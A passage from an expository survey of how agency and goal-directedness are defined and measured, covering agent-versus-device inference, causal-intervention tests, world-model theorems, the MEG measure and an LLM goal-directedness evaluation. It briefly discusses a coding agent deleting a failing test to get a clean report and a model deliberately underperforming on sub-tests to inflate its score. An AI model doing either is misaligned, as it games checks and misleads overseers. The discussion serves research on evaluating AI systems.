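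Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, had already found a related weakness in inverse reinforcement learning. If an observer doesn't know how rational a system is, more than one combination of a goal and a way of pursuing it can explain the system's behaviour. They also prove that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem. For example, a man who loses every game of chess may be a terrible player trying to win or a superb player trying to lose. Orseau and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that systems pursue goals in a particular way, with random mistakes. This assumption is reasonable for a triangle in a maze but less so for systems whose mistakes follow a pattern.

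### Tiny choices and lucky rocks

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections. It reads the method as a test of compression, in which a system is an agent if its goal gives a shorter description of its behaviour. One objection is that if a system makes only a single yes-or-no decision, the description of its behaviour is already about as short as it can be, so naming a goal doesn't shorten it. This seems right, but it limits where the method is useful more than it refutes the method, because an observer who has watched one binary choice should not expect to learn much.

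Kenton and colleagues' second objection is that the method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to block a pipe is optimal for reducing the flow of water, so the method might class it as an agent. The rock is a weak counterexample, because "stays where it is" is an extremely short device description and a goal could hardly improve on it. A printed book of chess openings would be a better counterexample. It lists strong moves for thousands of positions, and "it wants to win" is far shorter than the list. But the book would list the same moves if the rules of chess changed so that checkmate lost the game. Kenton and colleagues prefer to ask whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

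### Attributing beliefs as well as goals

In the gridworld, the observer knew the map and assumed that the triangle knew it too. Later work drops this assumption and examines when an observer can attribute both beliefs and goals to a system.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, use partially observable Markov decision processes. In these problems, the decision-maker cannot see the full state of the world but receives signals that depend on it, and earns rewards that depend on the state and the actions taken. An interpretation assigns each internal state of a machine a belief, which is a probability distribution over hidden states. For the interpretation to hold, whenever an input moves the machine to a new internal state, the new belief must be the one that Bayes' rule would produce from the old belief and that input. The machine's output must also always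 be the best action given its current belief.

Biehl and Virgo's worked example is a machine whose whole internal state is one number between 0 and 1. It produces one output when the number is below 0.1188 and another when it is above. The number updates exactly as a probability should, and the outputs are optimal for a known decision problem, even though the machine looks about as mechanical as a thermostat. The machine never receives the problem's rewards, which exist only in the interpretation of the machine as solving that problem. The beliefs that the interpretation attributes to the machine must be consistent but need not be true. For Biehl and Virgo, an agent is the machine together with such an interpretation.

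This method requires complete knowledge of the machine's internal dynamics, so an outside observer cannot use it. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, return to external behaviour and assume that the observer knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs. The observer then looks for an imagined environment, with a success signal attached, in which this behaviour gives the best possible chance of succeeding at least once. This environment represents both what the system believes and what it wants.

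Every system has at least one such interpretation. A system's behaviour is the only optimal behaviour for some imagined environment if and only if the system is deterministic. The proof that every deterministic system qualifies uses an environment in which any departure from the system's actual behaviour makes success impossible. A doorbell, for example, is interpreted as believing that it can never succeed unless it rings when someone presses the button. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) makes a similar point about a rock, which one can view as having the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock.

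McGregor and colleagues call their result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and present it as a challenge to the approach of *Agents and Devices*. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they go further and question whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents even in principle. Orseau and colleagues can answer this, because they never denied that every system has an agent description. They compare how well the descriptions account for behaviour after the observer has weighted them for simplicity, and a description that lists everything the system does as its goal is at least as long as the list. But that answer depends entirely on the weights. McGregor and colleagues concede that their own framework cannot determine which attributions are more natural or useful, which is the part of Dennett's idea that *Agents and Devices* tried to capture.

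Their framework also shows how a system's goals can distort the beliefs an observer attributes to it. Suppose a system's first step succeeds nine times out of ten. If it succeeds, the system enters a room where pulling lever A brings a second success. If it fails, the system enters an identical-looking room where pulling lever B brings a first success. A system that needs to succeed only once should always pull lever B, because its choice matters only if the first step failed. An observer would conclude that the system was certain it was in the second room, although the chance of being there is one in ten.

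In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as inputs arrive. They define a good regulator as a system that can keep itself and its surroundings within some set of acceptable states indefinitely, provided it starts from a suitable state. The result applies directly to thermostats. The belief attached to an internal state is the set of outside conditions that can accompany that state while regulation continues.

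The theorem also covers a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so its attributed belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial. They put a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, at the other extreme. They do not yet have a measure of triviality. Such a measure might be more useful than the theorem, because it could separate systems that the theorem treats alike.

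### The thermostat under the formulas

The formulas that Orseau and colleagues used for gridworlds apply easily to a thermostat, though they did not run their method on one. In 100 readings covering two cycles of heating and cooling, two might be below 19.5 °C, two above 20.5 °C, and 96 in between, with the boiler on for half of these 96 and off for the other half. The device description needs four contexts, and the thermostat always does the same thing within each. With two possible outputs, a context that occurs n times adds ln(n + 1) to the description length, so the total is 2 ln 3 + 2 ln 49, or about 10.0.

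The agent description depends on the goal. With the utility function U = −|T − 20|, the best policy is to heat when the room is below 20 °C and stop when it is above. The real thermostat leaves the boiler on until 20.5 °C and off until 19.5 °C, so about half of its choices are wrong by this standard. The agent description scores about 71, slightly worse than a coin toss for every reading, and the thermostat is, beyond reasonable doubt, a device.

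If the thermostat's goal is instead to stay between 19.5 and 20.5 °C while switching as rarely as possible, every choice it makes is optimal. The penalty is then ln 101, or 4.6, plus a term for picking out this goal from the others on the list. With four equally weighted goals, as in the gridworld, the total is 6.0 and the probability of "agent" is about 0.98. With a thousand goals, the total is 11.5 and the probability is about 0.18. The thermostat's classification can therefore flip depending on how many candidate goals the observer considered.

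Because the observer averages evenly over all values of ε, a controller with two outputs that made the wrong choice all 100 times would get the same agent score as one that made the right choice every time. This is a simple case of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. An observer could fix it by giving small values of ε more weight, but that would require another assumption.

In Virgo and colleagues' terms, the thermostat is closer to the doorstop than to the detective. Its switch can be on or off at almost any acceptable temperature. When the switch is on, the belief attributed to the thermostat rules out little more than the very top of the acceptable range.

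### The coding agent under the formulas

The coding agent, like AlphaGo's policy network, has a short task but weights that are very long to write down. Suppose an observer records which of 200 files it opens at each of ten steps. If its goal were to repair the date function, two files would be equally sensible at each step, and the agent always opens one of them. The agent description then has a length of 10 ln 2 + ln 11, or 9.3 nats, which rises to 16.2 if the goal is given a prior probability of one in a thousand. A simple device table with no data on these situations gives each file a probability of 1/200 and has a length of 53 nats, so the evidence for "agent" is overwhelming.

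This result depends on comparing the agent model with a weak device model. The network itself is also a device, and if it gives each file that the agent opens a probability of 0.8, its loss is only 2.2. Only a penalty for its length can then keep it from being the preferred explanation. Whether the coding agent is classified as an agent therefore depends on how heavily the observer penalises billions of weights. This question didn't arise in the maze, where the device had 24 contexts.

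The calculation also requires knowing the best actions. Orseau and colleagues could compute the best move for every cell of their maze, but nobody can compute the best next command for repairing an unfamiliar program. The observer would need an expert, or another model, to judge which actions were sensible, and the result would depend on that judge's opinions. It would also depend on the observer recording files rather than words. Knowing that the agent's goal is to repair a function gives almost no help in predicting how it will phrase its next message, so the agent description would look much worse if the observer recorded the exact text.

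Even a confident conclusion that a system is an agent would not establish its goals and beliefs. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, points out that the same behaviour fits many pairings of a goal with a model of the world, and that nobody can recover both from behaviour alone without further assumptions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes this as a practical obstacle for research on AI systems, because researchers are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs. If the coding agent deletes a failing test, it may want a clean test report and know that the test is sound, or it may want correct code and believe that the test is mistaken. The record is the same in both cases. The user could tell the agent that the test is sound and see whether it still deletes it, but the method uses only the record and does not allow such experiments.

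## Testing whether a system adapts when its actions have different effects

We can experiment on the coding agent by telling it that a test is sound and watching whether it still deletes the test. Kenton and colleagues base their definition of agency on experiments. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm that sets its price to make a profit would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. This suggests that the firm chose the original price because of its expected effect on profit.

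### Object-level and mechanism variables

The formal version of the definition uses causal graphs. A causal graph has a node for each variable, and an arrow from one variable to another if changing the first directly changes the second. An experimenter finds the arrows by intervening, which means setting a variable's value instead of waiting for the variable to take it. For example, if a thermostat's switch closes on its own, an observer can conclude that the room was cold, but closing the switch by hand reveals nothing about the room's temperature.

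Kenton and colleagues divide the variables into two layers. Object-level variables record what happens on one occasion, such as which way an animal turns. Each object-level variable has a mechanism variable, such as how slippery the floor is, which determines how the object-level variable depends on its causes. The mechanism variable for a decision is the policy. A graph that shows both layers is called a mechanised causal graph.

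Researchers who use causal graphs usually assume that mechanisms are independent, so that changing one does not change the others. For example, the law relating altitude to air temperature is the same in flat countries and mountainous ones. A policy breaks this assumption because it changes when other mechanisms do, and Kenton and colleagues look for such changes to detect agents.

### The mouse on the ice

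A mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and in the left square with probability 0.1. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 otherwise.

If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese when it doesn't slip and the cheese is on the right, or when it slips and the cheese is on the left. The expected utility of choosing right is therefore 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and that of choosing left is 0.30. The table shows the same calculation for other settings of the two mechanisms.

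| Probability of moving as intended | Probability that the cheese is on the right | Choosing right | Choosing left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the two values swap and a mouse that adapts starts going left. The same happens if the experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slips.

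The mouse has to know about the change. One way to ensure this is to keep the new ice in place over many trials and record the mouse's choices once its learning has settled. This is a mechanism intervention. Placing the mouse in the left square during a single trial is an object-level intervention, and it gives the mouse nothing to adapt to.

The policy responds to both the ice and the cheese, but this does not show which the mouse cares about. The experimenter can find out by cutting links in the graph. Suppose the mouse's chance of getting cheese no longer depends on where it ends up, and the mouse knows this. A mouse that only wants cheese will stop adapting to the ice, because its position mattered only for getting cheese. A mouse that still adapts must care about the position itself.

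### From experiments to decisions and utilities

Kenton and colleagues turn these tests into algorithms, the first of which draws the mechanised causal graph. For every ordered pair of variables, it holds all the others fixed, varies the first and checks whether the second changes. The mouse example has three object-level variables (choice, position and utility) and three mechanisms, so the algorithm checks 30 ordered pairs. It then uses the cutting tests to label some arrows between mechanisms as terminal. An arrow into a policy is terminal if the policy still responds after the source variable has lost its own effects, but stops responding once the decision has lost its effects.

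A second algorithm identifies the agents from the finished graph. It labels a variable a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. For the mouse, the only terminal arrow runs from the utility's mechanism to the policy, so the algorithm correctly finds one agent that makes one decision to get cheese. The algorithm gives a yes-or-no answer for each variable. Other methods, such as maximum entropy goal-directedness, measure degrees of agency.

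Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms together recover the true decisions, utilities and agents under five assumptions:

- each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from every other agent's;
- agents maximise expected utility in every situation, whatever the experimenter changes;
- an agent with several equally good policies always picks the same one, so it never switches without a reason;
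- only decisions have mechanisms that adapt for the sake of their effects;
- the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

The fourth assumption is close to the definition, so the proof shows that the algorithms find whatever adapts in this way. It doesn't show that adapting in this way makes something an agent.

No real mouse satisfies the second assumption. Kenton and colleagues say that their method will still find a decision under weaker conditions, though it may also mislabel other things as decisions. One of these conditions is that the experimenter's changes must alter which policy is best. If the experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right from 0.9 to 0.6, as in the last row of the table, going right is still the better choice, so even a perfectly rational mouse keeps going right. A failure to adapt is therefore weak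 evidence against agency unless the experimenter has some idea of the system's goals.

The first assumption excludes some ordinary cases. Kenton and colleagues describe a robot that helps a human and shares the human's utility, but cannot observe the human's preferences directly. Their algorithm merges the two into a single agent. It would presumably also merge a programmer and a coding agent if their only goal were a working date function.

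Running all these experiments on a real system would be laborious, and often impossible. But in a comment on his co-author zac_kenton's forum post about the paper, Tom Everitt wrote that the paper's primary value is "conceptual clarification" and that the existence of practical algorithms is "almost irrelevant".

### A mistake about recommendation systems

The method clears up a confusion in an earlier paper by Everitt and others. A recommendation system that is rewarded for clicks may push its users towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. Everitt and his co-authors proposed instead rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. In their causal graph, changing the user's opinions could not affect the reward, so they concluded that the system would have no incentive to change them.

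Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the user model came from. Developers commonly build such models from past clicks, which reflect how people respond to recommendations. If people responded differently, the model would predict different clicks, and the system would learn a different policy. The policy thus adapts to how recommendations change people, which Kenton and colleagues interpret as goal-directed influence. The original conclusion could still hold if the developers obtained the predictions another way. But the original graph fits both cases because it leaves out the mechanisms.

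### Thermostats, trained policies and their makers

Kenton and colleagues apply their definition to a thermostat by imagining that someone has altered the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat does not adapt. When the room falls below 19.5 °C, the switch closes, the room gets colder, and the switch stays closed. The thermostat is therefore not an agent. It runs the heater for longer when a window is open, but this is the same policy producing different actions.

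But the designers would probably have designed the thermostat differently if they had known about the altered heater, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat together with its creation process is an agent. They also consider the training process in reinforcement learning an agent, because it would have produced a different policy if actions had had different effects. The finished policy generally isn't an agent, because it is frozen. By this reasoning, AlphaGo's policy network would not be an agent on its own, because it would keep choosing the same moves if the rules changed, like the book of chess openings. Orseau and colleagues, however, found it simpler to describe the network as an agent.

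Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This explains why a thermostat seems to have a goal, since its designers built it to keep rooms warm. But the reasoning applies to any object designed for a purpose. A carpenter would build chairs differently if human knees bent the other way, so by the same reasoning a chair together with its carpenter is an agent too. It seems more natural to call only the carpenter an agent.

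Including the creation process is more useful when the process continues after release. If a company retrains its recommendation system every week on the latest clicks, each version is fixed, but the sequence of versions adapts to whatever increases clicks. Someone who tested only this week's version would miss that adaptation.

### The coding agent's fixed weights

Kenton and colleagues don't say whether language models are agents, so what follows extends their definition. The coding agent's weights are frozen, like those of any trained policy. If "policy" means the whole function from transcripts to outputs, it never changes during a run, and the coding agent is an agent only in combination with its training.

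A thermostat has no way to receive the information that its heater now cools the room, but the coding agent can behave differently when its transcript contains new information about the effects of its actions. For example, if the user explains that the command for running tests now also publishes the program to customers, a capable coding agent would presumably stop running the tests after every edit.

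Later work on adaptation supports counting this as a change of policy. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, study agents that know what has changed in their environment and must act well without retraining, and they write the policy as depending on the change. Following them, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an agent as a map from interventions to policies. Such a map can stay fixed while the policy it gives varies, so fixed weights do not rule out agency. This seems the better reading, because otherwise a person with a fixed way of responding to news would not be an agent either.

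The coding agent must also adapt in order to achieve particular effects. To test this, the user could tell it that the system will discard every edit, and then vary the request. If the agent edits files in order to repair the program, it no longer has any reason to prefer one edit to another, and might just report the problem. If it keeps producing whichever edit the user requests, its edits depend on the request and not on their effects. If the result differs between tasks, the verdict would apply only to the model on a particular task. An agent that carries on as before may also not have believed the user, so it may not be aware that its edits will have no effect.

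### What successful adaptation implies about an inner model

A system that adapts well to many different changes presumably contains some information about how its environment works. Richens and Everitt prove a version of this. They measure performance by regret, which is how far a policy's expected utility falls short of the best possible. If an agent has low regret after each of a large set of changes, an observer who knows its utility function can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from its policies. The model covers all the variables that affect the utility, including those the agent can't observe. It is exact if the regret is zero. When the regret is small, the errors grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be missing.

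The proof finds the points at which the best decision changes. In a simplified example, the mouse stays where it is and guesses which square contains the cheese, with a utility of 1 for a correct guess. The experimenter moves the cheese to the left square with probability λ, which the mouse knows, and otherwise leaves it alone. The cheese is then on the right with probability (1 − λ) × 0.9, so an optimal mouse guesses right until λ reaches 4/9 and left after that. An observer who sees the switch at 4/9 can calculate, without observing the cheese, that the original probability of it being on the right was 0.5 / (1 − 4/9) = 0.9.

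The simplification was necessary because the theorem covers only tasks in which the decision does not affect the environment that determines the utility. This includes predicting a patient's risk of illness but not walking across ice to find cheese. Richens and Everitt expect that the restriction could be lifted. According to the title of a later paper, cited in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026), the result holds "even under mediation", meaning when decisions do affect the environment.

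The theorem also assumes that different environments call for different policies, and it excludes a few finely tuned environments in which some variables make no difference to expected utility. The most demanding assumption is that the agent copes with changes to every variable in the environment. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. To judge the patients' risks well without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. Few doctors, and probably no current AI systems, could cope with every change of this kind. An agent that copes with fewer changes would reveal less of the model.

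Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar theorem about agents that can pursue many goals in one environment. Here, actions do affect the environment. The agent sees the full state of the environment, which has finitely many states, follows rules that do not change over time, and always allows a way back from any state to any other. The agent's policy takes a goal as an input and involves no randomness. For every goal with up to n steps, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. An observer can then estimate P, the probability that a given action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

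√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The mouse's moves work with probability 0.75. An agent with δ = 0.1 reveals this probability to within about 0.09 if it can handle goals of 50 steps, and to within about 0.02 if it can handle 1,000. At 1,000 steps, even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent reveals it to within about 0.06.

To obtain the estimate, the observer gives the agent either-or goals. For example, the agent must try an action 100 times and have it work either at most r times or more than r times. Its first move commits it to one of these options. If an optimal agent switches from "more than r" to "at most r" when r reaches 75, the observer can infer that the action works about three times in four.

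The result has some experimental support. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about success rates. The procedure still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals. This is encouraging, but a folder of source code has far more possible states than this environment.

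The theorem implies nothing about the thermostat. A householder can change its goal by turning the dial, but each goal has only one step, and the error bound is useless when n is 1. Richens and colleagues also prove that agents pursuing only immediate outcomes don't need a model of the environment's probabilities, since they only have to know which action is most likely to work.

An agent needs less causal knowledge to cope with new goals than with new environments. Suppose damp air and a foggy window always appear in the same time step. An agent can learn how often its actions produce both without learning that the damp causes the fog. This is enough to pursue any goal involving the two, as long as the environment stays the same. But if somebody installs a window that never fogs, the agent needs to know whether the air will still become damp. Kenton and colleagues' definition concerns changes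 in the environment, so a system could follow varied instructions very well and still fail their test.

Both theorems concern what an observer can calculate from an agent's policy. Richens and colleagues say that their result does not show that the agent uses the model, for example to plan, and that they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows. To infer the model, the observer must also know the agent's goal. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the goal from a policy and a model of the environment. An observer who knows neither the goal nor the model still faces Levine's problem, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of goal and model.

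Richens and colleagues require the system to succeed at many goals in the real environment, so the model they recover has to be roughly accurate. This improves on the interpretations that McGregor and colleagues found for every deterministic system, in which the observer invents the environment.

The coding agent chooses its outputs partly at random and sees only part of its surroundings, so the 2025 theorem does not cover it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions, provided δ is below one half. The method needs this limit because an agent that flips a coin between the two branches of an either-or goal achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, even though its choice reveals nothing. Cifuentes also shows that, for agents that don't randomise, goals with just two alternative sequences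 of steps are enough.

Cifuentes points out that the extension has an odd consequence: an optimal agent must "know" the environment's probabilities even if every state looks the same to it. This is because the goals refer to hidden states, so the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell. In the proof, the agent chooses a branch with its first move and then moves at random until it succeeds or fails, however long that takes. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if the agent also had to be quick. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent would not always need to know the underlying environment.

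Even with these extensions, the coding agent does not clearly satisfy the assumptions. It would have to succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent on every goal of the required kind, and nobody can calculate the best possible success rate for a large program. The environment must also always let the agent return to any earlier state, which is impossible once it has deleted the only copy of a file.

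## Measuring degrees of goal-directedness, including in language models

Kenton and colleagues' method gives a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a measure of degree, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), based on Dennett's intentional stance. Roughly, MEG is how much better than chance an observer can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal.

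### The definition of MEG

To predict a system's behavior from its goal, an observer also needs to know how well the system pursues that goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of competence. For each expected utility that some policy could achieve, they find the most random policy that achieves it. They measure randomness by entropy, which is highest when all options are equally likely. Choosing the most random policy avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and its level of success.

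If M_U is the set of these policies for a utility function U, a system with policy π has the score

MEG_U(π) = max over m in M_U of E_π[Σ_D (ln m(D | observations) − ln(1/n_D))].

The sum runs over the system's decisions D, and n_D is the number of options at each D. The first term is the log probability that policy m assigns to the system's choice, and the second is the log probability of making that choice by random guessing. E_π averages over what the system actually does. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat.

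For a single decision, each policy in M_U chooses option d with a probability proportional to exp(β × E[U | d]), where E[U | d] is the expected utility of choosing d. When the rationality parameter β is 0, the policy chooses every option with equal probability. Larger values of β favour options with higher expected utility more strongly.

Suppose the better of two options has a utility of 1 and the worse has −1, and a system chooses the better one 70% of the time. The best predictor also gives the better option a probability of 0.7, which requires β = ½ ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.42. Its average log probability is 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 = −0.61. A random guess gets ln ½ = −0.69, so the score is 0.08 nats.

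| How often the system chooses the better option | Average log probability from the best predictor | MEG in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | 0 |
| 70% | −0.61 | 0.08 |
| 80% | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.69 |

The rows for 80% and 100% match the paper's own example, in which a mouse goes towards or away from some cheese. The last row may be surprising, but a mouse that always avoids the cheese is as predictable as one that always finds it, and such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of giving a negative score to any policy that does worse than chance, but leave the sign out for simplicity.

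Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the MEG score, because halving β gives the same predictions. By contrast, if an observer plugs a known utility function into an existing method from inverse reinforcement learning, the mouse would get a higher goal-directedness score for cheese worth 2 points than for cheese worth 1. MEG is also always zero for a goal the system cannot affect.

MEG scores add up over decisions, which makes them hard to compare between tasks. A system that makes the better choice in 70 of 100 separate decisions scores about 8.2 nats, while a system that makes ten perfect decisions scores only 6.9. This fits MacDermott and colleagues' interpretation of MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, because 100 decisions provide more evidence than ten. So a higher score doesn't always indicate a system that pursues its goal more consistently.

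### Searching for an unknown goal

An observer may suspect that a recommendation system is trying to influence its users but not know how. MacDermott and colleagues handle such cases by calculating MEG for every utility function in some class and taking the highest score. The observer can also specify just the variables that the system might care about and allow any utility function over them. If the only variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, the mouse can effectively only prefer getting it, prefer not getting it, or be indifferent.

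They also prove that if a system's decisions can affect a later outcome only through some earlier variables, the system is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the outcome. A system that pursues a goal for next week must therefore also appear goal-directed about tomorrow, so an observer can find evidence of goal-directedness without waiting a week.

The algorithm for a known goal starts with a value of β, the system's assumed level of rationality. It works backwards from the last decision to calculate how useful each action is to a system with that level of rationality, which gives a predicted policy. It raises β if the real system achieves more utility than the predicted policy would, lowers β if it achieves less, and repeats. The score has only one peak as β varies, so this procedure finds the maximum. For an unknown goal, a neural network represents the utility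 function, and the algorithm adjusts the network along with β. This search can settle on a utility function that isn't the best one, so it gives only a lower bound on the score.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the algorithms in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The system starts at one end of the top row and must reach the other end, but most of the top row is a cliff and wind sometimes blows the system towards it. The system gains 10 points at the goal, loses 10 at the cliff and loses 1 on any other square. In one experiment, they made the task easier by enlarging the goal region, and measured optimal policies for each version.

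| Length of the goal region | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The middle column mostly falls because more policies succeed at an easy task, so success is weaker evidence of a goal. The last column stays high because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, so a reward for reaching just those squares predicts its moves better than the true reward does. The first row illustrates the lower bound, since the search found nothing as good as the true reward.

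In the other experiment, policies took a random action with probability ε and otherwise acted optimally. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 nats for the fully optimal policy to 2.4 at ε = 0.1 and 0.2 at ε = 0.5. This is probably because MEG assumes that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, whereas these policies are as likely to step off a cliff as to make any other mistake. Orseau and colleagues' agent model assumes this sort of random error and would probably have fitted these policies well. An observer who uses either measure therefore has to guess both the system's goal and how it makes mistakes.

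### How exactly to specify the goal

MEG depends heavily on which variables the observer considers. If they include the system's own actions, any policy without randomness gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very informative. If the observer overlooks the variable the system's goal concerns, the score may be misleadingly low.

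Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that even a correct guess at a goal leaves it vague. A mouse that heads for cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or any food. It may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. All of these goals predict the same moves in a maze with one piece of cheese. An experimenter could tell some of these goals apart, for example by swapping the cheese for fruit, but each new experiment leaves finer distinctions untested.

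Rajcic and Søgaard also consider a maze with no cheese, where walking at random is as good a strategy as any other. MEG gives every policy zero in this maze, but they point out that zero is also the highest possible score there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. This objection seems weak if MEG measures evidence, because nothing a mouse does in a maze without cheese can show whether it likes cheese.

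Their example of two mice competing for the same cheese is more troublesome. A mouse that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, and the other mouse's best move depends on which. Methods exist that account for how each mouse reasons about the other, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively.

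MEG also describes a system only in the circumstances where it was observed. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move leads them to spend their time in different places. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that combining MEG with Kenton and colleagues' interventions might help separate real goals from ones that happen to fit a particular setting.

### Separating ability from effort

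A mouse that finds the cheese 70% of the time might have a poor sense of smell or little interest in cheese. Its MEG score is 0.08 nats either way. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these explanations by asking how far a model uses the abilities it has towards the goal it is given. Their score is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result),

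where each result is an average. A score of 1 means that the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean that the researchers had underestimated the model's abilities.

One of their tasks is to build the tallest possible tower from two of the available blocks. The invented figures below, in centimetres, show how this score can differ from task success.

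| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average tower from two random blocks | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Average tower with full use of the model's ability | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| Average tower that the model builds | 16.5 | 16.0 |
| GD | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Model A builds taller towers, but Model B has the higher score because it does as well as its limited ability allows.

The difficult part is estimating how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities. Everitt and colleagues do this by testing each step of the task separately. To build the tallest two-block tower, a model has to estimate the heights of the blocks from noisy measurements, which it can repeat any number of times. The researchers first ask it to estimate the height of just one block, and record its errors. They then run a simulation that adds one of these errors to each block's true height and picks the two blocks that seem tallest.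 The true height of that tower, averaged over 10,000 simulations, is what the model should achieve.

The study used three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and four main tasks:

- Information Gathering: build the tallest two-block tower after measuring the blocks;
- Cognitive Effort: given the heights, work out how to divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower tower is as high as possible;
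- Plan and Execute: work out the same division and then build it, although the environment changes 20% of actions at random and sometimes adds an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia;
- Combined: do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

For the later tasks, the researchers also tested how well each model could list the possible arrangements, calculate their heights, choose the best one and build a given arrangement.

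### Results for eight language models

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built two towers without taking any more. The pair was worse than it could have built.

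Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Neither was perfect at Plan and Execute, but both scored close to 1 on it because they built towers about as well within the larger task as in isolation. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement but no better than the other models at the full task, which lowered their scores.

*GDM paper*, a forum post about the study, puts Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%, and calls the measure "mostly saturated". These models might still do less than they are capable of on harder tasks. But these four tasks can hardly show whether a later model is more goal-directed than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already scores close to the maximum.

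The researchers also tried to change a model's motivation by telling Gemini 2.0 Flash, before the Information Gathering task, either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". Encouragement improved its performance and discouragement worsened it, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed well below what the simulation predicted for full use of its ability.

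Input length alone doesn't explain the low scores, even if models get worse as their input gets longer. Everitt and colleagues checked this by leading the Gemini models through all the steps in one long conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the same steps themselves, though Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception.

### What the capability-relative score can miss

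The score relies on the assumption that models try harder on the small tests than on the full task. A model that was equally careless on both would have a low estimated ability and a perfect score. The drop in measurements suggests that many models tried harder on the small tests, but it can't show that they tried as hard as they could. A model that deliberately underperformed on the small tests would seem more goal-directed than it was.

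A low score may also reflect a conflict between goals. Developers often train models to give short answers and finish promptly, which could discourage the models from measuring a block ten times. Everitt and colleagues compare this to an animal that saves energy while pursuing food. They measure only how far a model pursues the goal in the prompt, so a model with a low score might still be strongly directed towards another goal.

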